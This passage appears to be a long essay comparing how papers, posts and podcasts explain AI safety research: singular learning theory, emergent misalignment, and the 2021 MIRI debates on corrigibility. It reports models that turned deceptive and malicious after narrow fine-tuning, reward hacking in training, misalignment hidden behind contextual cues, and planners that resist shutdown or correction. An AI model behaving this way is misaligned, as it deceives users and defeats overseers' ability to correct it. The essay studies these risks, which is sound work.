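When the tolerance ε shrinks by a factor of 100, the range for w² shrinks by a factor of 10, but the range for w⁴ shrinks by a factor of only about 3. The learning coefficient is the exponent of ε in the width of the range, so it is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. The curve w⁴ is flatter at the bottom, so more settings are almost as good as the best one.

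*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) expresses this in bits. The coefficient, λ, is the number of extra bits needed to specify the acceptable region each time the tolerance halves. It is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴. A lower coefficient therefore means a simpler solution. If the loss is a sum of d squares, one for each parameter, the coefficient is d/2, which is why counting parameters works as a measure of complexity in ordinary statistics. In a neural network, the coefficient can be much lower than d/2.

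The coefficient matters because of what it implies about learning. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and updates it as data arrive. With n examples, it favours regions where

F ≈ n × L + λ × log n

is low, where L is the loss and F is called the free energy. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another, but a coefficient that is lower by 5. After 1,000 examples, its extra loss costs it 10 and its simplicity saves it about 35, so the learner prefers it. After 10,000 examples, the extra loss costs 100 and the simplicity saves only 46. Somewhere in between, the learner switches to the more accurate and more complex solution. Researchers call such a switch a phase transition, and they hope to use the coefficient to detect similar changes inside real networks during training.

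### Four explanations by overlapping people

Lau and colleagues, including the University of Melbourne mathematician Daniel Murfet, defined a local version of the coefficient and developed a way to estimate it. The local version describes one trained network rather than a whole class of models.

In *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Liam Carroll introduced a series of posts based on his master's thesis and thanked Murfet as his "supervisor and editor-in-chief". Murfet was the guest in Filan's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). He later appeared with Jesse Hoogland, his colleague at the research group Timaeus, in *Embryology of AI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz's podcast about AI in general.

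Murfet contributed to all four explanations, so their differences are unlikely to come from rival views of the theory. He only partly originated the theory, and he told Filan that most of what he was describing was Watanabe's work.

| | Lau and colleagues | Carroll | Filan and Murfet | The Cognitive Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge assumed | University statistics and machine learning | Basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus | Similar to Carroll's series | General familiarity with machine learning |
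| Mechanism | Exact definition | Definition built up from examples | Rule for a special case | Picture of valleys, with the coefficient only named |
| Worked example | Two losses with two parameters each | w², w⁴ and several others | Sums of eight, nine and ten squares | None for the coefficient |
| Motivation | Why huge networks can be simple | Why neural networks can generalise | Deep learning first, AI safety much later | AI safety from the introduction |
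| Stated confidence | High where true values are known | High for the theorems, low for their relevance to AI | Varies from claim to claim | Mostly high, lower for large models |
| Main limitation given | No true values for most real networks | The link to ordinary training is unproved | The same link, and doubtful estimates | The work is at an early stage and needs more computing power |
| Errors | A wrong sign in an appendix | Several slips in the formulas | A transcription error that reverses a phrase | Wrong speaker names and a loose definition |
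| Time to reach the coefficient | Fourth page | Under 20 minutes of reading | Under 16 minutes | More than an hour, apart from a mention in the introduction |

The reading times for Carroll's first two posts come from LessWrong's topic page *Singular learning theory*, which lists 5 minutes for the introduction and 15 for the post that defines the coefficient. Readers who check the algebra will need longer. The AXRP figure comes from the podcast's timestamps, where the opening explanation ends at 16 minutes.

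### The definition

In *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, Carroll builds up to the definition of the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), another name for the learning coefficient, by first trying a simpler measure of complexity that fails. This measure counts the directions in which the loss curves upwards. He motivates it with the loss w₁² in a model with two parameters. The second parameter does nothing, so we can discard it and say that the model really has only one.

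He then tries the loss ½w₁²w₂². At the point where both parameters are zero, the curvature is zero in every direction, so this method would count no parameters. That count is wrong, because the loss rises when both parameters change together. Measuring how fast the volume shrinks solves the problem, and Carroll shows that it gives the expected answer in the easy case. A reader who follows this knows what the coefficient is and why the more obvious measure doesn't work.

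Murfet explained the idea to Filan much faster, by asking him to imagine a loss that looks like a sum of ten squares near its lowest point. The loss also has other low regions, at slightly higher values, that look like sums of nine or eight squares. The coefficient is half the number of squares, so it is 5 at the lowest point and 4.5 or 4 in the others. The solutions with fewer squares are less accurate but simpler, and a Bayesian learner has to trade accuracy against simplicity.

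This example gets a listener to the trade-off within a few minutes, but it doesn't explain w⁴. A listener who had heard only the rule about squares would see one parameter in use and guess 1/2, when the answer is 1/4. They might also think that the coefficient counts the parameters in use, which Carroll's second example refutes. Murfet warned that the rule wasn't the definition and offered to explain the definition. Filan instead asked how the coefficient affects Bayesian inference. He had attended a week of lectures on the theory the year before, so he may well have known the definition already.

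On The Cognitive Revolution, Hoogland said that the bottom of the loss landscape has valleys and canyons along which one can walk without changing the loss, though people usually imagine a round basin. When a network has more of these, its parameters can change in more ways without changing the function it computes, so the function is simpler. Murfet later called the measure of complexity the local learning coefficient, but nobody said how to calculate it or gave an example value.

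Listeners did hear a fair description of how researchers estimate it. Hoogland compared this to hitting the model with a hammer and seeing how it responds. Lau and colleagues' estimate is

λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss after small random changes − loss before them).

The method favours nearby settings with low loss, so the changes are not completely random. But a listener who remembers the hammer has understood most of the procedure.

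*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines λ in a short paragraph, by saying that the volume of the region within a tolerance c of the minimum scales as c^λ. That is enough for a mathematician, but a newcomer would probably not see why it matters. An interview can be more than a hundred times as long as that paragraph and still leave out the definition.

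### Mistakes and the readers who found them

The written versions contain more visible mistakes than the interviews, partly because they contain more formulas. In the preprint's appendix, Lau and colleagues subtract the entropy of the data from a measure of the model's error to get the average loss, when they should add it. The mistake doesn't affect the coefficient, because the entropy is the same for every parameter setting.

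Carroll's mistakes could confuse a beginner more. He gives (w + 1)²w⁴ as an example of a loss with two perfect settings, and lists them as −1 and 1. The second should be 0. He also says that the volume always shrinks as ε^λ. Lau and colleagues give the full formula,

V ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m − 1),

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. Carroll's simpler version is correct only when m is 1. In his own example, ½w₁²w₂², m is 2. The coefficient is still 1/2, but a reader who calculated the area to check the formula would find an extra logarithm.

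Several of Carroll's readers did this kind of checking. One reader, Leon, posted more than a dozen questions, including whether a formula for recovering the dimension from two volumes was correct. Carroll agreed it wasn't and corrected the post. Leon also asked whether a model with more than one perfect setting is always singular in the interesting sense. Another researcher explained that isolated copies of the same solution are easy to handle, and that the theory is needed when perfect settings are connected. Other readers pointed out the wrong zero and a missing logarithm in a different formula, but both mistakes are still in the post.

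The comments partly served as an interview. Leon could work through the algebra before asking, which a podcast host can't do in the middle of a conversation, and the answers are next to the text that confused him. But few readers write a list like his, and people who read the post before he did didn't benefit from it.

Spoken explanations have their own kinds of error. In the AXRP transcript, Murfet appears to describe deep linear networks as products of matrices and "known nonlinearities". He must have said "no nonlinearities", since a linear network has none. He also refers to a shape he is drawing with his hand, which listeners can't see.

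The Cognitive Revolution's transcript attributes some of Murfet's sentences to Hoogland, including one in which the speaker calls himself an algebraic geometer. In his recorded introduction, Labenz describes singularities as directions in which a model can move without changing its loss, but Murfet explains in the interview that they are points where the slope is zero in every direction. The two ideas are closely related in this theory, but someone who learned the term from the introduction would have trouble with the paper.

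### The gap between the theorems and real training

The theory's main limitation is that its theorems describe a Bayesian learner, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. Nobody has proved in general that stochastic gradient descent favours the same solutions as a Bayesian learner.

Carroll says at the start of his series that the theorems are rigorous but their relevance to modern deep learning is speculative. When Leon asked whether gradient descent should also move towards settings with low coefficients, Carroll said researchers expect it to, but called this "just a postulate for the moment".

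Filan spent much longer on this. He asked whether phase transitions happen in real networks or are just a curiosity of the Bayesian theory. Murfet said he had been sceptical himself a year earlier. His group had since found four or five stages in the training of language models with three million parameters, most of which didn't show in the loss curve. Filan replied that they were slightly visible. Murfet agreed, but said that without the other evidence, anyone who found stages in the curve would be guessing. He still wasn't certain that the idea applied to very large models.

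Filan also asked how large a network researchers could measure. Murfet had at first been extremely pessimistic, because estimating the coefficient seemed to require knowing in detail what a Bayesian learner believes about millions of parameters. But the method turned out to be accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where mathematicians know the true value. For language models, Murfet said researchers had basically no idea whether the estimates were correct, although he trusted changes in an estimate more than the estimate itself.

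Lau and colleagues report the same limitation more briefly. When they trained an image classifier with a higher learning rate or smaller batches, its estimated coefficient fell and its accuracy on new images rose. They couldn't check the estimates against true values, so they advise comparing networks that differ in only one respect. A careful reader could infer from this how far to trust the numbers, but wouldn't learn how much the result surprised one of the authors.

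Filan's most informed question was about generalisation, the ability to do well on new data. He doubted that a low coefficient was enough to explain it, because the explanation also depends on which functions the parameters produce. Murfet recognised the argument from Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, and Filan confirmed that it had inspired his question. Skalse argues that neural networks must have a bias towards simple functions, and that the puzzle is where this bias comes from. Murfet replied by listing the steps that nobody had yet justified, including the one from Bayesian learning to ordinary training. He thought that researchers could still use the theory to suggest which of two similar solutions training was more likely to reach, and that they could test this.

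Labenz raised the same problem without knowing the literature. He understood that engineers can add a penalty to make a network simpler, but he didn't see why training would favor simple solutions without one. This is close to asking why gradient descent should behave like a Bayesian learner. Murfet answered that a point chosen at random in the loss landscape would probably be in a broad region, and that regions with larger volume are easier to find during descent.

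That is a helpful intuition, but gradient descent doesn't choose points at random, and the reply leaves out that the connection is unproved. Filan would probably have objected. Labenz said that he could keep asking such questions all day, and moved on to another topic. A generalist can ask the right question without knowing enough to notice what is missing from the answer.

### What the generalist drew out

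Labenz's confusion often led to useful explanations. He asked how anyone knew the valleys existed, since researchers can test a network on only a limited number of examples. Someone who already accepts the theory might not think to ask this. Murfet explained that mathematicians can calculate the loss exactly and find the flat directions in very small networks with artificial data, and can study simplified models of larger systems. For realistic networks, they have to look for signs of flatness experimentally.

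He also asked more persistently than Filan about the order in which networks learn. Hoogland had described an experiment in which a neural network sees pairs of numbers, x and y, related by a hidden linear rule plus some random noise, and has to predict each y from its x. If the model trains on a few rules, it memorises them, and if it trains on many, it learns a general method. In some cases, it finds the general method first and switches to memorising later.

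This is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and discovers the general rule much later. Labenz asked how both could happen, and asked again when the first answer didn't satisfy him. Murfet then explained that a network can reduce its free energy in two ways. Usually, its complexity rises but its loss falls by enough to outweigh that (n × L falls by more than λ × log n rises). In grokking, its loss on the training data is already about as low as it can be, so it can improve only by finding a simpler solution (λ falls while L stays the same). Because Labenz asked twice, the interview includes the explanation of the formula that a beginner would find easiest to remember.

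The two hosts also introduced AI safety at different points. Filan told Murfet early on that he wanted to postpone it until they had covered the theory, and the chapter on the theory's benefits for alignment starts after an hour and a half. Labenz began with safety, describing in his introduction one AI that shares human values and another that has only learned to please people, and saying that we can't reliably tell them apart. Hoogland later connected this to the theory, suggesting that two solutions that look the same during training might have different geometry around them.

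One of Labenz's mistakes led to a more original argument. He asked whether reward hacking was a case of a model generalising too far. Murfet said no, because the term technically means finding a way to get more reward than the intended solution would. But he thought a preference for simplicity could be dangerous. AI safety researchers often hope that this preference would remove a hidden plan to take over, since such a plan adds complexity. Murfet worried that a model might also simplify the good behaviour its developers wanted.

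He compared this to the Windrush scandal in Britain. The government had allowed people from the Caribbean to settle without documents, but later required documents for access to services. Officials applied the simple rule, and the government deported some people who had the right to stay. Murfet admitted that he had no evidence that any current reward hacking was a simplification of this kind. The idea still gives listeners a reason to care about the theory, and Lau and colleagues' account of it doesn't include that reason.

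### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six colleagues reported emergent misalignment in a 2025 paper. Evans directs TruthfulAI, a non-profit that studies how language models behave. He discussed the work in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, which Qureshi (2026) recorded over two days in June and July 2026.

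Listeners need far less preparation for this interview than for the ones on singular learning theory. Evans defines the effect and gives an example within about two minutes of the first question. He and his colleagues trained a helpful model to write code with security flaws, and it then became deceptive, gave malicious advice and praised the Nazis. A listener doesn't need to know how to program to see why this is surprising.

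Evans also explained how the researchers narrowed down the cause. The misalignment disappeared when they removed the flaws from the code but kept the training data nearly the same otherwise. Most of it also disappeared when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore depended both on the flaws and on the model giving bad code to someone who hadn't asked for it and might not notice.

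Zershaaneh Qureshi's best question came from her own misreading of the results. She said she had first taken them as showing how a malicious person could tamper with a model, a problem that better protection against tampering would solve. Evans answered with later work by Anthropic, in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during realistic training and then developed unrelated bad behaviour. He added that some of Anthropic's internal models, trained to help with any request, had turned out somewhat misaligned without anyone intending it. An expert might not have foreseen that a listener would draw Qureshi's conclusion.

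She then asked why the effect happens, and suggested that it might be simpler for a model to become broadly bad than narrowly bad. Evans said that nobody had a full explanation, but he found it useful to think about the assistant that the model is playing. The model's training data would fit either a generally malicious assistant or one that is malicious about code and good in every other way. The second is very strange, and the model has probably never encountered such a character in its earlier training.

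One can write this argument as a comparison of odds:

odds after training = odds before training × how much better one character explains the data.

If both characters explain the flawed code equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds between them don't change. If a generally malicious character was ten times as likely as the other to begin with, it is still ten times as likely afterwards. This resembles singular learning theory, in which a learner also has to choose among solutions that fit the data. But Evans didn't give probabilities, and he pointed out that networks can learn very specific behaviour without generalising it.

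Other researchers have looked for that narrower solution. The title of Soligo, Turner and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2025) matches Qureshi's suggestion. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They also found that the training changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. Both findings fit the idea of a general change in character, although failing to find a narrow solution doesn't show that none exists.

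### What a specialist might have pursued

Qureshi didn't follow up on some technical points. When Evans described the security class experiment, he mentioned a "wrinkle" called conditional misalignment, but she next asked why stronger models are affected more. The title of a later post by Evans, "Conditional misalignment: Mitigations can hide EM behind contextual cues", suggests that the wrinkle is important. A model may seem safe in ordinary tests and still misbehave when something in the conversation resembles its training. A listener who missed this could conclude that adding a harmless reason to the training data solves most of the problem.

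A specialist might also have challenged the explanation based on the assistant's character. In an earlier talk, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Evans reported that the effect appears even in models that haven't yet had the training on human preferences that helps make an assistant helpful and harmless. If so, the explanation can't rely only on damage to a personality created by that training. It could still work if the model learned about good and bad characters from its original training text, but Evans would have had to add that.

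The talk also gives a slightly different explanation, which is that training rewards malicious behaviour in one area and nothing pushes the model to stay good in the others. This explains why the bad behaviour can spread, while the argument about characters is meant to explain why it does. Someone who knew both explanations could have asked Evans how they fit together.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the original result in a few lines. It distinguishes emergent misalignment from an ordinary jailbreak, a distinction that Evans and Qureshi don't make in their half hour on the subject. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with harmful requests, whereas a misaligned model may still refuse them while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. The summary also lists later experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations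 of extreme sports had the same effect on several families of models. But it gives no example of a misaligned answer and hardly explains why the result surprised people, so it is more useful to researchers than to newcomers.

Evans said that the helpful character sometimes answers and a misaligned one sometimes does, and that repeating the same training gives different amounts of misalignment. Zhang and colleagues also found that the effect varies across questions. The interview's chapter titles, such as "how LLMs turn evil", make the behavior sound much simpler, so people who only skim them will come away more certain than people who listen.

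### Other differences between the versions

The interviews differ because of their dates as well as their hosts. Labenz and his guests treat the report on Anthropic's Claude 4 as recent, which places their conversation in about mid-2025, a year after Filan's. By then, Timaeus had studied models with up to seven billion parameters, whereas Murfet could give Filan only preliminary results at 160 million. Better evidence may therefore explain some of Murfet's greater confidence with Labenz. The number-prediction experiment that helped Labenz so much was also new that year. Lau and colleagues revised their paper too, and the version with results for 100 million parameters cites work from 2024.

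Practice could have helped the later interviews. Evans had given his talk more than a year before he spoke to Qureshi, and Hoogland presents similar material in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. But Murfet was less exact about the coefficient with Labenz than he had been with Filan, despite an extra year of practice. That difference probably has more to do with the questions and the intended audience.

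Hoogland, one of Labenz's two guests, sometimes did the host's job. More than an hour in, he worried that they had gone too deep into technical details and restated the whole argument from the beginning, so some of the interview's accessibility is due to him. He had a different starting point in Filan (2024), *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, a short interview recorded at a workshop. In the description, Filan assumes that listeners may already know the local learning coefficient and asks whether they have heard of the refined version.

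Readers can't tell from the published transcripts how many false starts or failed explanations an editor removed, and they may find an answer clear even though listeners struggled with it.

Labenz was a generalist only with respect to singular learning theory. He co-wrote the paper on emergent misalignment with Evans and six others, so if he had interviewed Evans about it, he would have been asking a co-author about work they had done together.

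## The 2021 MIRI conversations and the summaries they needed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had argued for years that aligning a powerful AI system is extremely difficult, but by his own account he had had little success explaining why. In late 2021, other alignment researchers tried to get him to explain his reasons in written conversations.

MIRI set up Discord channels where Yudkowsky exchanged messages with people who disagreed with him. The first was Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI. The two met on September 5 and 8 for at least three hours each day, while Nate Soares of MIRI moderated and other researchers read along. After each meeting, Ngo wrote a summary in a shared document for Yudkowsky to correct. The first published log, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), corrects typos and a few confusing sentences and moves some messages, but it omits nothing of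 substance except some names.

In later logs, Paul Christiano and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra discussed with Yudkowsky how suddenly AI would become powerful. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, joined after them. The series on LessWrong was 198,846 words long, or about 14 hours of reading at 240 words a minute.

### What Ngo's questions made explicit

Yudkowsky expected that once a few developers had built AI capable of destroying the world, others would be able to build it too within three months to two years. He thought someone would have to use the first systems to prevent that, a step he called a pivotal act. His stand-in example was building microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on.

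Ngo hoped that AI could help solve alignment before it became dangerous. He thought a system might understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue large goals over long periods. Yudkowsky thought that solving very hard problems requires consequentialism, or choosing actions for their effects, and that a system good at this for one purpose would be good at it for others. He compared it to an AI trained to drive red cars, which could also drive blue ones.

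Ngo asked whether this ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that his view ruled out very little. He said a system might prove theorems by combining a huge number of shallow patterns. If a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he added, he would switch to that line of research at once.

When Ngo brought up solving scientific problems, Yudkowsky asked him to predict why that would raise more problems than proving theorems. Together they identified three differences. People have to judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to design experiments. Designing an experiment means searching for an arrangement that will have particular consequences, which is a form of planning. Ngo suggested an AI that only analysed data from experiments it had no part in. Yudkowsky agreed that this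 might be more dangerous than mathematics but less dangerous than active science, but he couldn't see how it would save the world.

These exchanges turned a general claim about intelligence into a rough scale of tasks. They also showed that the two men disagreed more about whether a safe AI could do enough than about whether one was possible.

### Where they talked past each other

Ngo had come to ask questions, but Yudkowsky already had guesses about what was stopping people from agreeing with him. In a note he added before publication, Yudkowsky admits that this makes him look evasive, because he often seems to digress instead of answering.

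He also doubted that he could explain consequentialism by talking about it. He compared his opponents to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation with a more complicated design. He thought people would learn to recognise the underlying problem only by working through many examples, and he hadn't figured out which examples to give them.

This resembles the surgeons' trouble putting their skill into words, and a question about a particular case helped here too. Ngo asked whether writing a poem line by line counted as planning. Yudkowsky then recalled that thinking about human intelligence and evolution hadn't been enough for him to grasp the idea. He understood it when he wrote a story about time travel, in which events had to happen in a way that kept the past consistent. No mind chose those events, but they led to a particular outcome as reliably as a plan would.

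In another exchange, Ngo asked whether a cat's consequentialism lies between the part of its brain that handles vision and the part that controls movement. Neither he nor Yudkowsky knew enough anatomy to say. Yudkowsky eventually answered that the consequentialism has no single location. When a cat misses a mouse, its brain changes slightly in many places, so its habits come to work together to catch mice even if none of those habits contains a plan.

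Ngo also asked Yudkowsky to summarise Ngo's position, but Yudkowsky wasn't sure he could do so without turning it into a straw man. As a result, readers rarely saw whether Yudkowsky had understood Ngo's views, although Ngo repeatedly restated Yudkowsky's.

### Running summaries

In speech, a listener can correct a paraphrase only while the speaker still remembers it. Ngo's written summaries gave Yudkowsky time to object to individual words, and the published log includes the corrections.

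Ngo first wrote that, in Yudkowsky's view, alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to giving up. Ngo changed the phrase to "will be very far from adequate", and Yudkowsky objected to "will" again, because he wasn't making an unconditional prediction. He accepted the sentence once Ngo added "on our current trajectory". The correction took two days. A reader of the first version would have thought Yudkowsky believed nothing could help.

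Yudkowsky also objected to Ngo's emphasis on consequentialism. Ngo had called it "the core concept" that people have trouble grasping, and Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a". Yudkowsky said he hadn't spent much time talking about consequentialism until people started arguing with him. Ngo replied that he had stressed it because it kept coming up.

This problem could affect any interview. A topic may take up an hour because it is central to the interviewee's thinking or because the interviewer doubts it, and a transcript doesn't show which. Yudkowsky eventually added a request at the top of the log that people not describe any point in it as his main argument, after similar requests further down hadn't worked.

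### The moderator's analogy

Soares arguably gave the clearest account of consequentialism in the log. After the second meeting, he wrote several pages about points he thought Yudkowsky had failed to get across.

Soares asked readers to imagine a plan for a start-up company that succeeds almost every time, whatever competitors do. To work that well, the plan must include ways of recovering when something goes wrong. This makes it powerful no matter who or what wrote it, but doesn't guarantee that its goal is good. Its parts also have to work together. Someone who follows a plan to trade five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, loses an orange for nothing.

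He compared a plan whose parts all work together to a laser. To hit a distant target in any conditions, the beam must refocus in fog and find its way around mirrors. People who shut an AI down are like fog, and people who try to change its goals are like mirrors. The AI's developers therefore want its plan to overcome every obstacle except the developers themselves. Alignment researchers call an AI's willingness to accept such correction corrigibility, and the analogy suggests why it might be hard to combine with effective planning.

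Yudkowsky called this a good analogy, then added that he already knew why the conclusion was true. So his approval shows that Soares had represented him accurately, but not that a newcomer would understand the analogy. Soares was doing much the same job as Wentworth's adjunct distiller. MIRI later quoted the analogy at length in its short summary of the log.

### Shah's corrected summary

In November, Shah emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary for his newsletter and said that a conversation is much harder to summarise accurately than a paper or blog post. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last log in the series, includes the emails, so readers can compare his draft with the version in the Alignment Newsletter (2022).

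| Shah's draft | Objection | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Presents Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions | Presents his argument "in this dialogue" |
| Expects catastrophe unless people find a way to constrain the goals of AI plans | Yudkowsky didn't want to rule out other solutions | Expects catastrophe "by default" |
| Safe AI that does alignment research is plausible but unlikely | Yudkowsky thought it wasn't plausible, because work that powerful is dangerous | AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly already dangerous |
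| Ngo wants to use "narrow AI" | Ngo also meant general systems that fall short of being able to destroy the world | Ngo wants AI without "world-destroying intelligence and agency" |

The third correction is the most important. Yudkowsky's objection was that any AI good enough at alignment research would be dangerous, but Shah's draft gave the impression that Yudkowsky mainly doubted whether a limited AI would be good enough. Shah wrote "plausible" because Yudkowsky had called something similar one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles". Although Shah was an expert and read carefully, he took this remark about miracles as a partial concession, and Yudkowsky noticed.

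Shah asked whether the argument was Yudkowsky's main reason for pessimism, one of several independent reasons, or a side issue that happened to come up. Neither the published emails nor the newsletter contains an answer. Yudkowsky's critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), writing that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to respond to.

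Shah's emails led to a further conversation, which exposed a misunderstanding about corrigibility. Yudkowsky said he expected an AI's planning ability to carry over from safe training tasks to dangerous ones, while its corrigibility would not. They argued for more than half an hour before Shah explained that he saw corrigibility as a way for an AI to learn what people want, so that its developers don't have to specify every outcome. Yudkowsky, who had introduced the concept, meant properties that would stop a system from wanting to kill its developers after they built it wrong.

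The next day, Shah wrote a summary that separated the two purposes, which he said he hadn't distinguished before. Soares replied that he still wasn't confident they had understood each other. Shah already knew that "corrigibility" could cause confusion, because he and his colleagues at CHAI had treated MIRI's and Christiano's versions as separate concepts. He still lost track of the distinction during the argument, and a monologue by either man would probably not have revealed the mix-up.

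### One argument in four versions

Ngo, Shah and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, all summarised Yudkowsky's reply to the natural suggestion of building an AI that makes plans but doesn't carry them out.

In the log, Ngo first proposed an AI that writes plans for humans to look at. Yudkowsky answered that a human reader adds little protection. If a superintelligent system designs a dangerous microscopic machine, he argued, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person types them into an email.

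Ngo then changed the proposal to an AI that plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky conceded that this might be noticeably safer, because such a system wouldn't be trying to affect the real world. But someone could give it the real world as its next hypothetical, and it would become dangerous without any internal change.

Soares pointed out that readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. He presumably meant that a trivial program could carry out each plan.

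| | The log | Ngo's summary | Shah's published summary | Alexander's essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed safeguard | People read the plans, then the AI plans only for hypothetical situations | The AI plans for hypothetical situations | The AI states plans without executing them | Both, as separate safeguards |
| Why danger remains | Powerful planning is dangerous in itself | A small change makes the AI plan for our situation | People may not understand a plan that aims at the wrong goal | People can't check the plans, and the AI may contain a model of a malevolent agent |
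| Concession | Hypothetical planning might be noticeably safer | It might be slightly safer | None | It is slightly better than nothing |
| Main illustration | A time machine that makes paperclips | A device that selects futures with a chosen outcome | None | A perfect text predictor |

The Alignment Newsletter covers the whole debate in about 500 words. Its version of this argument explains how an AI could cause harm without acting on its own, because people would carry out a plan they had misunderstood. Shah's draft said that an AI that only states plans "might be an improvement, but not a big one". He removed the sentence because Yudkowsky denied that such an AI would be a significant improvement if its plans were powerful enough to save the world. The final summary is faithful to Yudkowsky's view of that proposal, but it leaves out a related one, the hypothetical planner, which he conceded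 might be safer.

Alexander's *Practically-a-book review* (2022) assumes much less background. He explains that a chess program is a "tool" that does one thing and can't consider learning to drive. An "agent" makes plans to achieve goals, as people do. Ngo's question is then whether tools can keep getting more powerful without turning into agents. Alexander also separates the two safeguards, which are easy to confuse in the log, and asks how well his readers could check a design for a microscopic machine.

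To explain the remark about one line of code, he invented GPT-∞, a system that predicts text perfectly. Asking it to complete a paper that solves alignment seems safe, but it could also complete a story about what a malevolent superintelligent agent would do in our situation. To do that perfectly, it would need an accurate model of the agent, and connecting that model to the system's outputs would make the system dangerous.

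The example is easier to picture than anything in the log, but it changes the argument. In Alexander's version, the danger comes from a malevolent agent that the predictor has modelled. Yudkowsky's planner doesn't need to contain such an agent, because any sufficiently powerful plan for the wrong goal could be deadly. Alexander also told readers that both men used "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like". Yudkowsky had warned Ngo against imagining a deep difference between systems with and without drives, and he told Shah that he would try to avoid the word "agent" if someone got stuck on it.

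Alexander presented GPT-∞ as what he thought Yudkowsky meant, and he quoted the original exchange at length, so readers can see where the two differ. Shah's summary is closer to Yudkowsky's argument because Yudkowsky corrected it, but it gives newcomers fewer ways to picture what the words mean.

Alexander also asked how likely a planning system was to become an agent by accident, a question he thought the debate had neglected. After reading the log, he accepted that this could happen, but he couldn't tell whether the chance was 50% or 99%. Yudkowsky gave him a rule of thumb that a safety measure which seems 99% likely to work has perhaps a 50% chance in real life. The rule shows that Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on how often he expects plans to fail as well as on the argument about consequentialism, though it doesn't give the probability Alexander wanted.

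### How readers reacted

Alexander thought the dialogues were pretty good and valued the rare chance to see such a discussion in public, though he also described trudging through them. He had once found the case for tool AI convincing, but Yudkowsky's reply changed his mind. The passage about the cat's brain also excited him because it suggested an answer to his old question about willpower. Shah reasonably left the cat out of his summary, so someone who read only the newsletter could not have made that connection.

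Jaan Tallinn, another participant in the series, was pleased to see someone probe Yudkowsky's views so intensively. One reader concluded that Yudkowsky was basically right but argued his case poorly. Another complaint was that Yudkowsky kept mentioning pivotal acts instead of explaining why intelligence would make a system pursue goals in the real world.

Beginners got stuck on points that Ngo already understood. Under the first log on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked what "consequentialist" meant. Someone answered that it meant reasoning from ends to means and traced Yudkowsky's use of the word to a 2007 post. Another reader asked why machines that melt GPUs would be harder to align than self-driving cars. He had assumed that the machines were the AI, but the worry was about the AI system that would design them.

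Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, one reader's notes on the series, describes the second log as frustrating because it dwelt on general principles of reasoning. Ngo also rarely stated his own opinions, so the reader found it hard to see why he was asking his questions. The reader praised Soares's moderation and wanted him to control the discussion more firmly.

Ngo noticed the imbalance as well. In late September, he wrote up his own case for optimism because he had "spent a lot of the debate poking Eliezer about his views". The same reader reread that document several times and still wasn't sure what its argument was, so the dialogue format can't be the only reason the series was hard to follow.

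The series ended with an open question session on LessWrong. One participant said that the newer logs had made them less sure what corrigibility was. Another pointed out that the series was as long as a novel and asked whether anyone would invest in summarising it. The person who wrote MIRI's short summaries had no plans to write more but hoped that others would. This person preferred in-depth summaries of part of the series, built around the writer's own view, to shallow summaries of all of it. Alexander's January 2022 essay is largely the kind they preferred.

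A reviewer later called one of the logs perhaps the best of the series. The reviewer regretted spending two years supporting an alignment field whose plans, in their view, assumed that Yudkowsky's arguments were false. They thought closer engagement with the dialogues might have prevented this, and wished the logs had been more accessible or had gone on to discuss what people should do if the arguments are right. The reviewer had helped edit an early version of the log, so even someone who knew the material well wanted more help using it.

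### A record or an explanation

MIRI could reply that these complaints misunderstand the project. It described the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw" and wanted to give readers a relatively unfiltered view of the debates. Such a record has to keep the detours and failed explanations that a good lesson would cut. It also let readers check Shah's and Alexander's summaries against what Yudkowsky had typed, without having to trust an editor.

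But the participants also wanted to explain something to the public. Soares raised objections that he expected readers to have, and Ngo asked how well the discussion was conveying what the others wanted it to. Yudkowsky avoided referring to unpublished work because outsiders wouldn't be able to follow. It is therefore fair to judge the logs partly as explanations, and many readers needed more explanation than the logs gave.

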